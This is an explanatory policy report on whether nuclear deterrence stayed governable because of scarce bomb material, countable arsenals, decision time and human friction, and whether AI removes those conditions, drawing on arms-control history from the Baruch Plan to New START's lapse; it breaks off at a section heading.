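# Why nuclear deterrence could be governed, and whether AI removes the conditions

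## Deterrence and the three conditions for governing it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the would-be attacker expect to lose more than it could gain. The idea became central to military strategy after August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each. In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and would now be to avert them (quoted in an essay on AI and deterrence from the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute). No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

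Over the following decades, governments controlled nuclear weapons through treaties, inspections, electronic locks and chains of command. A common explanation is that three conditions made this possible: hardly anyone could obtain the material for a bomb, leaders usually had time to think before they acted, and people decided whether to launch after an alarm. Many writers now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) removes all three. Others doubt that these conditions mattered that much and give more credit to luck.

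### A country that loses nine missiles in ten

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each have 100 nuclear missiles, and each missile can destroy a city. B fires first, aims at A's missiles and destroys 90 of them. Strategists call this a counterforce attack, meaning an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces to prevent or limit retaliation. B may still lose ten cities to A's ten remaining missiles, even though its attack would count as a crushing victory in ordinary war. A has a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If B's leaders can foresee this, they have no reason to attack.

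The number of survivors matters more here than the share B destroys. Suppose each of A's 100 missiles has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, whatever happens to the others. The chance of A losing them all is then 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. If B improves its attack so that each missile has only a 1 per cent chance of surviving, the chance of A losing them all rises to about 37 per cent. A reckless leader might gamble on those odds, as might a frightened one who believed A was about to strike anyway.

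That sum depends heavily on the assumption that each missile's chance of survival is the same "whatever happens to the others". If all of A's missiles are on submarines and B learns to track submarines reliably, the missiles will probably all survive or all be destroyed. Much the same is true if B can cut the links that carry orders from A's leaders. Those links are part of nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces.

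When A and B both have a dependable second strike, neither gains by striking first, even in a crisis. This is called strategic stability. It weakens when one side doubts that its missiles would survive an attack, because it then has a reason to fire them before it loses them. That side might adopt launch on warning, which means firing when an incoming attack is reported, before any warhead lands. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists launch on warning among the likely responses to new threats, along with giving field commanders advance authority to fire. Both steps make retaliation harder to prevent, but they also make it easier to launch by mistake.

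The example has only two players and assumes that leaders calculate, which the roundtable's introduction calls untenable in light of behavioural psychology. It also assumes that both sides accept being vulnerable. The historian Francis Gavin, a contributor to the same roundtable, holds that the United States never truly accepted that an adversary's weapons should deter it, and that its war plans reflected an ambition to win. Still, the example shows why second-strike capabilities are the first thing to examine. Horowitz (2026), writing in the same journal, lists many ways in which AI might cause trouble, from machine error to the speed of war, and concludes that AI's effect on strategic stability will depend fundamentally on those capabilities.

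### Governable is not the same as safe

In this report, a weapon is governable when states can limit it, monitor it and keep it under deliberate political control, although meeting these conditions does not guarantee safety.

Rivals can govern a weapon together only where they want some of the same things. *National Insecurity of AI* (Allison, 2024) describes two such interests. First, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted as few other nuclear powers as possible, so both worked to keep other countries from getting the weapons, and the non-proliferation regime grew out of that effort. Second, each wanted the other's government to keep tight control over the decision to launch. When the United States developed permissive action links, electronic locks that block the use of a weapon without the president's authorization, it had an interest in the Soviet Union developing an equivalent.

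States then developed many ways to govern nuclear deterrence. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) lists, among others, alliances, early-warning systems, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), export controls, and US–Soviet arms-control treaties with provisions for verification (checking that the other state keeps the agreement). According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, states chose the instruments they were willing to agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

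Two states may therefore keep every treaty between them and still depend on one officer's judgment during a false alarm, as the Soviet Union depended on Stanislav Petrov's in 1983. The long absence of nuclear war does not show how good the control was, because either careful management or luck could have produced it. Telling them apart requires studying particular decades and alarms, and making claims specific enough to be proved wrong.

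### Three claims about the nuclear age

On the usual account, few actors could make nuclear weapons. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that few states could enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on an industrial scale, and that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are hard to move across a border unnoticed. The claim would be wrong if a state or terrorist group had built a bomb without a large plant, or if large plants had regularly escaped detection.

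Scarcity made nuclear weapons countable. Their material came from a few large plants, and most of the finished weapons sat on missiles, bombers and submarines, so each superpower could estimate fairly well what the other had. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, contrasted AI with nuclear technology, which "was large and could be counted". Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, says that the count and constant contact between leaders helped the two sides avoid a nuclear exchange during the Cold War. Negotiators tallied warheads and launchers, and surveillance confirmed the tally, so both sides knew roughly how their arsenals compared.

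Weapons that can be counted can still be hard to find. A missile submarine deters because B knows that A has it but not where it is. Arms control depended on knowing the totals, even though deterrence required keeping some of the locations secret.

The second claim is that leaders also had reflection time, meaning time to check information and weigh choices before they had to act. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, so distance alone cannot have supplied much of it. Some of it came from the ability to strike second, since a government whose missiles will survive an attack can wait to see whether a reported attack is real. Evidence for the claim would include crises in which leaders used extra hours or days to check what they had heard and then chose differently. A record of choices made in minutes on unchecked reports would count against it.

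The remaining claim is that human friction could stop a mistaken launch. Human friction is the delay, doubt, refusal and required consent that people and procedures put between a signal and an act. The evidence has to be cases where a person or a rule actually kept an alarm from leading to a launch. Cases that depended on who happened to be on duty are weaker evidence, because a safeguard of that kind is close to luck.

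### The AI counterpart of each condition

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a program repeatedly runs the model on huge amounts of data, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model, which is called inference. *The Age of AI* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021) illustrates the two stages with the antibiotic halicin. A model first learned how the structure of molecules relates to their antibiotic effect, and researchers then used the trained model to predict which other molecules would work. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute (chips and electricity). Answering a single query takes far less, though serving millions of users takes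 a lot in total. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download.

The book, which Kissinger wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, contrasted nuclear weapons with AI a year before ChatGPT came out. Kissinger had already made part of the case to an audience at MIT, saying that AI weapons could be harder to control because rivals would develop them in secret and gain from each other's ignorance, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019).

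Kissinger and colleagues name three qualities that have traditionally helped to keep military and civilian technology apart. Differentiation means that a technology has only military or only civilian uses. Concentrated control means that a government can manage it easily because it does not spread by itself. Magnitude of effect is its destructive potential. Nuclear technology has civilian uses and enormous destructive power, but governments can control it because it depends on nuclear plants and materials. They describe AI as useful for nearly everything, hard to contain because it amounts to lines of code, and potentially very destructive. They also expect restraint to be harder to achieve with AI because states will widely acquire and use it, whereas strategists never found a workable doctrine for using nuclear weapons.

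The argument has a weakness. The book says most algorithms can run on single computers or small networks, which puts them beyond a government's control, but it also says training requires a lot of computing power. Copying and running an existing model can be inexpensive even though training a new frontier model is not.

Scarcity is harder to maintain for AI because models are cheap to copy. A state that wants a second bomb has to find more fissile material, while a second copy of a model costs little more than the storage. Klyman and Piliero write that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can prevent its spread, and users can inexpensively strip out its safeguards with further training. Yet they describe advanced chips as a finite physical input and say the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of compute. Building a model may therefore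 still require scarce inputs, even where copies are no longer scarce.

AI threatens countability because it can be concealed. Paper filters on British and American weather aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. The Modern War Institute expects no equivalent signal when someone first deploys a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in every intellectual field. This contrast is slightly overstated, because data centres are large buildings with large electricity supplies and observers can count them. However, counting them does not reveal what the models inside can do.

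The speed of AI could reduce reflection time. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt put launch-on-warning systems at the top of his list for treaties and said that humans may have no time to make the decision in an active cyberwar. According to a Hoover Institution essay on Kissinger's ideas, a human override slows the response, and an enemy whose systems work at machine speed could exploit the delay. But space-based sensors give military staffs more time to understand a crisis, as *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out, and AI that sorts data well may help leaders pick out the signals that matter.

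Opacity, in turn, makes human friction harder to exercise. An officer who doubts a colleague's warning can ask for the reasons, but a model may be unable to give reasons that a person can check. The roundtable's introduction adds that real nuclear crises are so few that developers may have to create training data from simulations and wargames. Operators may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over their own judgment or other evidence. If a system is nearly always right, operators could find it harder to refuse when it is wrong, though there is no nuclear record on which to test that.

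### AI inside deterrence, and AI as the thing to govern

These pairings mix two questions. One is what happens to nuclear deterrence when states use AI in warning, intelligence and war. The other is whether states can govern AI itself as they governed nuclear weapons.

Protecting nuclear deterrence from AI and stopping the spread of dangerous models are separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, calls this low-hanging fruit. But even if every nuclear state fully complied with a far more demanding agreement on the same subject, a laboratory could still publish the weights of a dangerous model. Conversely, if Washington and Beijing put every advanced chip under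 inspection and no third party could train a powerful model, both governments could still use their own licensed models to hunt for each other's submarines.

The political scientist James Fearon gives a different answer to each question. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas, will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. He also thinks it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more actors. It is consistent to be alarmed about the spread of AI while being fairly calm about deterrence.

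The questions overlap in places. South Korea has no nuclear weapons but already leans towards a conventional counterforce strategy against the North, as the Modern War Institute observes, so if it acquires AI for tracking and targeting, that could affect a nuclear crisis on the peninsula. According to the institute's essay, nuclear security comes down to controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also includes controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

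### What 43 studies do with the nuclear comparison

Scholars have written a good deal on the second question. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history or theory for lessons about AI. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work, and checked reference lists for more. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, so her sample probably over-represents writers who think the comparison is worth making.

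Hatz sorts comparisons between AI and nuclear technology by the problem they address. Some use the years after the discovery of fission in 1938 to examine how societies first handle a transformative technology. Others borrow strategic concepts, as in a proposal to deter any bid for AI dominance with the threat of sabotage. Many concern institutions and treaties, especially whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A newer group uses nuclear power regulation as a model for domestic rules on safety, liability and accident reporting.

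Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, private firms lead its development, it changes quickly, software is harder to inspect than uranium, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. They also argue that a civilian reactor can run without the steps peculiar to bomb-making, while no comparable line separates a harmless model from a harmful one, since a system that helps chemists find drugs may also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They think the differences outweigh the similarities, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* takes the same position.

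Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear weapons differ but argues that the comparison is still useful. Nuclear theory supplies terms, such as deterrence and stability, for describing exactly how AI differs. The radical proposals of the 1940s make it respectable to discuss radical proposals now. Past failures serve as warnings. In one of the works she reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. Even a nuclear policy that does not fit AI can be instructive, because the mismatch shows what is different about AI. For example, states could try to control chips as they control uranium, but chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect, and releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

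This is a good defence of the comparison, but we can learn from a difference only if we know what the missing feature did in the nuclear case. If scarce material did not make nuclear weapons governable, its absence from AI proves little. The nuclear age also happened only once, a limitation Hatz takes up from Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the scholars she reviews. There is at least some reason to doubt that scarcity was what mattered. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, failed while only one country had the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is also among the 43, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. On their reading, the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and shared an interest in keeping other countries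 from getting the bomb.

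## Scarce bomb material and countable weapons, from 1945

Knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon spread much faster than the material needed to build one. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study for the US Congress, ranks obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium as the greatest single obstacle for most countries that want a bomb. This supports the usual account that scarce material kept the number of nuclear states small. But the obstacle was much greater in 1945 than in 1985, and many countries that could have overcome it chose not to.

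### Why the material was harder to get than the knowledge

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a uranium bomb. Enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, is difficult because the two isotopes have very similar chemical and physical properties. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls enrichment the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 per cent. Highly enriched uranium starts at 20 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is typically enriched to 90 per cent or more. The alternative is plutonium, which forms inside a reactor as the uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. A state then has to separate the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing.

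Governments still classify detailed weapon designs, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought that a dedicated state could reconstruct much of the information with enough time and money. The office saw little point in strict export limits on high-performance computers, because a first-generation bomb does not require such computers.

A nuclear weapon produces no nuclear explosion below a critical mass, whereas a chemical weapon kills roughly in proportion to the amount of agent it spreads. Nuclear inspectors can therefore work with a threshold. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls its threshold a "significant quantity" and sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount in 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

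Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that these figures are the approximate amounts at which the agency can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb, with an allowance for losses in manufacture. People often mistake them for the minimum needed to make one. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically short of money. The threshold therefore depends on what member states will pay for as well as on physics.

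The 1993 study put the minimum cost of producing one bomb's worth of material a year at about $200 million, for a state that worked openly and faced no international controls. A larger, secret programme could cost 10 to 50 times as much and might still fail or be discovered. That range includes the cost of a bigger arsenal, so it does not show what secrecy alone costs. Iraq spent 10 to 20 times the minimum, or many billions of dollars, on pursuing several enrichment methods at once and keeping them secret.

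A later estimate is far lower. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and a former adviser to the US State Department, wrote in 2014 that a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces the passage. The two estimates probably cover different costs, and Kemp's is for the plant alone, not the work of turning uranium into a weapon. Even so, the bottleneck clearly depended on the machinery available, which changed a great deal after 1945.

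### Plants that other countries could see

One of the first large enrichment plants was K-25 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which the United States built during the Second World War. It used gaseous diffusion, pushing uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter isotope passes through slightly faster. The Department of Energy's history of the site describes 54 connected four-storey buildings in a U almost half a mile long. At its wartime peak the plant employed some 12,000 people, according to Kemp, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

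Such a building is hard to hide from a satellite, but nobody had satellites in 1945. The United States kept the purpose of K-25 from most of its citizens, and the Soviet Union learned about the American project mainly from spies. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, recounts in Asterisk that a 1949 US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest, but the Soviet Union tested one within months. The size of the plants helped foreign observers only once those observers could see inside a closed country, which the United States began to do regularly from space in 1960.

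Visibility also depended on law. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that do not have nuclear weapons must put their nuclear plants under IAEA inspection. If intelligence officers find an undeclared plant, they therefore have strong evidence of a violation, with a narrow exception for military uses such as submarine propulsion. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts this with chemical weapons. Civilian chemical plants are hundreds of times more numerous than nuclear ones, and many could make either poisons or pesticides, so an inspector cannot infer the owner's intent from the equipment's capabilities. Data centres are more like chemical plants than nuclear ones, even if chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium.

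The gas centrifuge made uranium enrichment easier to hide. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outwards, and it uses far less space and power than gaseous diffusion. Kemp writes that by the 1960s a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would have fitted into a high-school cafeteria. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), American officials foresaw more than fifty years earlier that a determined country could build such a plant in secret. The claim that nuclear programmes were visible because they were huge really applies to the diffusion plants and production reactors of the early decades.

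### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, published a plan for international control of atomic energy. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer drafted much of it. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report rejected a simple ban backed by inspectors. If every country ran its own enrichment plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to judge each government's intentions, which could change overnight.

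The report proposed that an international authority own the uranium supplies and run all the dangerous plants, while countries kept safer activities such as research. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries. A government that seized those on its own soil would still need time to make bombs, and its rivals would have warning and plants of their own.

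Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman chose as his negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy the bombs and then discuss controls.

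Each order would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its programme while the United States still held bombs. Gromyko's would have had the United States disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and it went no further.

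Better wording would probably not have saved the 1946 plan for international ownership. Robichaud argues that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a shared threat. He cites Gromyko's recollection that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. A memoir written four decades later is weak evidence of Stalin's private views, but the Soviet programme did continue at speed throughout the talks. Bomb material was scarcer in 1946 than at any time since. International ownership was feasible because there were few plants to own, but scarcity gave neither government a reason to accept it.

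By the early 1960s most forecasters expected the bomb to spread. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara thought many more could follow as costs fell. Four of the eight eventually built weapons, but only China and Israel did so within ten years.

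The United States and the Soviet Union began serious negotiations on a treaty in 1965. Under the NPT of 1968, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but agreed not to help others get them. All other members agreed not to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline.

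Safeguards work much like an audit. The state declares its nuclear material and plants, and keeps accounts of what enters, leaves and stays in each plant. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material often enough to notice the loss of a significant quantity before anyone could turn it into a weapon. This is fairly easy with fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but harder in plants that handle uranium or plutonium in bulk, as powders, liquids or gases. In a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

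The treaty was weak at first, and Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out until 1992. Several countries with weapons programmes, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, also stayed out for many years, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Governments strengthened the treaty only after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and the CIA predicted that ten more countries might follow. Exporting countries agreed on a list of nuclear goods they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and formed a suppliers' group to restrict the most sensitive ones.

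Safeguards still had an obvious gap, because inspectors went mainly to places a state had declared. In the early 1990s the IAEA learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. Iraq, also a member of the treaty, had developed a way of enriching uranium with large electromagnets. Western intelligence agencies did not detect that work before the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq then buried some of the equipment in the desert to hide it from UN inspectors. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access but applies only in the states that have accepted it, about 140 so far. Robichaud still thinks a careful cheat with enough patience would probably succeed.

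This record supports the claim that building a bomb depends on scarce material, but gives weaker support to the claim that secret efforts to build one will be detected. No state has built a bomb without a plant to make the material, and no terrorist group has built a bomb. But important secret work escaped notice in several countries, sometimes for years, and Iraq's was large and expensive. Nobody can work out how often detection fails, since the only secret programmes on record are those that somebody eventually discovered.

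### Why most capable states stopped short

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Specialists disagree about whether the number stayed low because other countries could not get the material or because they did not want the bomb. Peter Jenkins, a former British diplomat, says in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that this question has divided the American nuclear community since 1945.

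Kemp (2014) makes a strong case against the supply explanation. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls can catch. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his study covered 21 centrifuge programmes and drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He concluded that technology had once been a barrier, but that this barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now muster.

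Most of the countries with centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Kemp says many governments seem content to be able to build one if they need it. Where countries failed for lack of ability, as in Libya and possibly Iraq, he blames political and bureaucratic institutions that could not run a research programme well. He recommends that governments worry less about technology and more about why states want the bomb, whether for security or status.

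Alliances are probably the best-supported explanation on the demand side. The United States offered to protect allies that did without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own. McNamara's list fits this fairly well. Germany, Japan and Australia were under American protection and did not build bombs. India, Israel and South Africa had no formal guarantee from a nuclear-armed ally, China had fallen out with the Soviet Union, and all four built them. The explanation fits less well for Sweden, which was neutral but stopped its weapons program, and for Britain and France, which built nuclear weapons despite their alliance with the United States.

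Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may matter even more. The NPT has 191 signatories, and all 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region. The norm's effect is hard to separate from that of the guarantees, inspections and sanctions, however, because they developed together. The norm also came too late to explain much of the restraint of the 1950s and early 1960s, when about a dozen countries were considering or pursuing the bomb.

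One good defense of the supply explanation is timing. Kemp dates the disappearance of the technical barrier to the 1970s and 1980s, so it lasted for at least the first 25 years. During that time the alliances settled and the superpowers negotiated the NPT. If every government had been able to build a small centrifuge plant in 1950, many might have built bombs before there was a treaty to join. This is only an inference, but it suggests that scarcity was important early on, even if other factors mattered more later.

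The other reply is that supply affects demand. A government deciding whether to build a bomb considers the cost, the time needed and the risk of being discovered. Export controls and inspections increase all three, as does the possibility of an attack like Israel's air strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A country that chooses not to build the bomb may do so partly because other countries have made it not worth the cost and risk.

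Keeping terrorists from getting a bomb depends almost entirely on controlling material, because a group without territory or allies has little use for a security guarantee and may welcome condemnation. The weak point in those controls is theft or sale rather than production. In 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Office of Technology Assessment warned that buying stolen material could be many times cheaper than making it. It found no reliable evidence that anyone had smuggled a militarily significant quantity out of the former Soviet Union.

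Scarcity therefore seems to explain the slow start and much of the protection against terrorists, while governments' choices, which can change, better explain why so many capable states stopped. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook, reports that some influential figures, including world leaders, now advocate nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. In 2025 several European states showed interest in nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement those with the United States. In May 2026 the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

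AI could also make secret programmes harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes a race between technologies that help states build weapons and technologies that help others detect them. Its simulations assume that AI drives rapid growth in the first kind, which eventually levels off, while detection improves in steps. Uncertainty about whether anyone would notice a programme then increases. This result depends heavily on the assumed growth paths, and the simulations are not evidence that AI has yet helped any state hide a plant. But they point to a real weakness, because centrifuges have already made the plants that observers need to find much smaller.

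### Counting the superpowers' weapons

Few states had the bomb, but the leading ones had enormous numbers of warheads. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein 2025) puts the American arsenal at about 7,000 weapons in 1958, 20,000 in 1960 and 31,000 in 1967. In the 1980s the two superpowers had about 70,000 between them. McNamara estimated in 1964 that around 400 would be enough to kill a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. Fissile material was hard to obtain for a country without plants to produce it, but this scarcity did not keep the superpowers' arsenals anywhere near the size that McNamara's estimate would justify.

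The superpowers could count each other's forces because, from the 1960s, their satellites photographed missile silos, submarine yards and bomber bases. SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, relied on these photographs in 1972 when it froze the number of launchers, meaning silos for long-range land-based missiles and tubes on missile submarines. Neither side could inspect the other's bases, but both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other "national technical means" of verification, or to deliberately hide weapons from them.

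Launchers were easy to count but were a poor measure of destructive power, because engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. A silo still counted as one launcher after a missile with three warheads replaced one with a single warhead. Both countries added thousands of warheads while staying within the agreement.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A ban is easier to check than a ceiling because a single forbidden missile proves a violation, much as a single national enrichment plant would have under the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. But the missiles were small enough to move by truck, so satellites could not reliably find them all. The two governments let each other's inspectors visit their bases, check the declared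 stocks and watch the missiles being destroyed.

Inspectors also kept a permanent watch at the gates of a missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk in Russia, was still making a permitted long-range missile that closely resembled a banned one, so the Americans measured what came out. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

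New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, counted warheads as well as launchers. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, including those not deployed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the limit on spare launchers was meant to keep either country from expanding its deployed force quickly.

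According to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, the United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year, notified each other of changes and could each make 18 inspections annually. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts then exposed its front section, keeping the warheads covered to hide their design, and the inspectors counted them. If one missile in ten had carried an undeclared warhead, ten random checks would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. The inspections could miss small breaches, but a large one would have risked detection.

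New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many bombs or missiles it could carry, and put no limit on warheads in storage or on shorter-range weapons. The two countries' ceilings added up to 3,100 warheads, but on SIPRI's figures Russia and the United States had roughly 8,100 usable warheads between them in January 2026. The treaty gave each government good information about the weapons the other could launch soonest, but much poorer information about the rest of its arsenal.

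The verification system broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia stopped sending data. The United States responded in kind. In its report for 2024, the State Department said that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times. American intelligence could still rule out a large breach from a distance, but it could no longer count warheads precisely enough to rule out a small one.

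New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty cap on the two countries' strategic weapons. There had also been no binding cap between 1977, when SALT I's limits on offensive weapons lapsed, and 1994, although many reports, including the Federation's, called the 2026 lapse the first since 1972. SALT I's successor, SALT II, never entered into force, but the two governments informally kept to its limits until the United States abandoned them in 1986. The combined arsenals peaked during the gap between binding caps. Formal limits on numbers cannot explain how deterrence survived those years, although the two sides could still see much of each other's forces.

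Both countries could now add warheads fairly quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that their deployed arsenals could nearly double if each loaded its missiles and bombers to the maximum, though it considers that very unlikely. The United States could put weapons on its bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads to submarines would take many months. The Federation worries more that planners who know less about the other side will prepare for the worst case, which would encourage that side to expand too.

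Nuclear weapons are becoming harder to count for reasons that have little to do with AI. Britain announced in 2021 that it would no longer publish the size of its stockpile, and President Emmanuel Macron made the same decision for France in March 2026 while ordering more warheads. China has about 620 warheads by SIPRI's estimate and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. It rejects numerical limits as long as its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

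On the day New START expired, President Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty rather than an extension, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). American officials met Russian negotiators in Geneva later that month and planned to meet the Chinese the next day, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026). In October there was still no replacement, and the Kremlin called for urgent talks, according to *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November. They agreed that nuclear risks must be reduced and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026) in the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

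None of the three governments seems likely to admit visiting inspectors soon, so a future agreement may have to do without them. One of the Federation's researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton have proposed that states cooperate in checking one another's forces with their own or commercial satellites. With that cooperation, satellites could count silos, mobile launchers, submarine tubes and bombers. They could not show how many warheads a missile carries under its nose cone, which New START's inspectors used to check by having the cone opened.

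## How leaders gained time to decide, 1949 to 1963

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, a government would have had several hours to respond to a nuclear attack, because only aircraft could deliver such a weapon. By the early 1960s it would have had half an hour at best, however many missiles its rival had. If leaders still had time to think, it was no longer because the weapons were slow.

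### From hours to minutes

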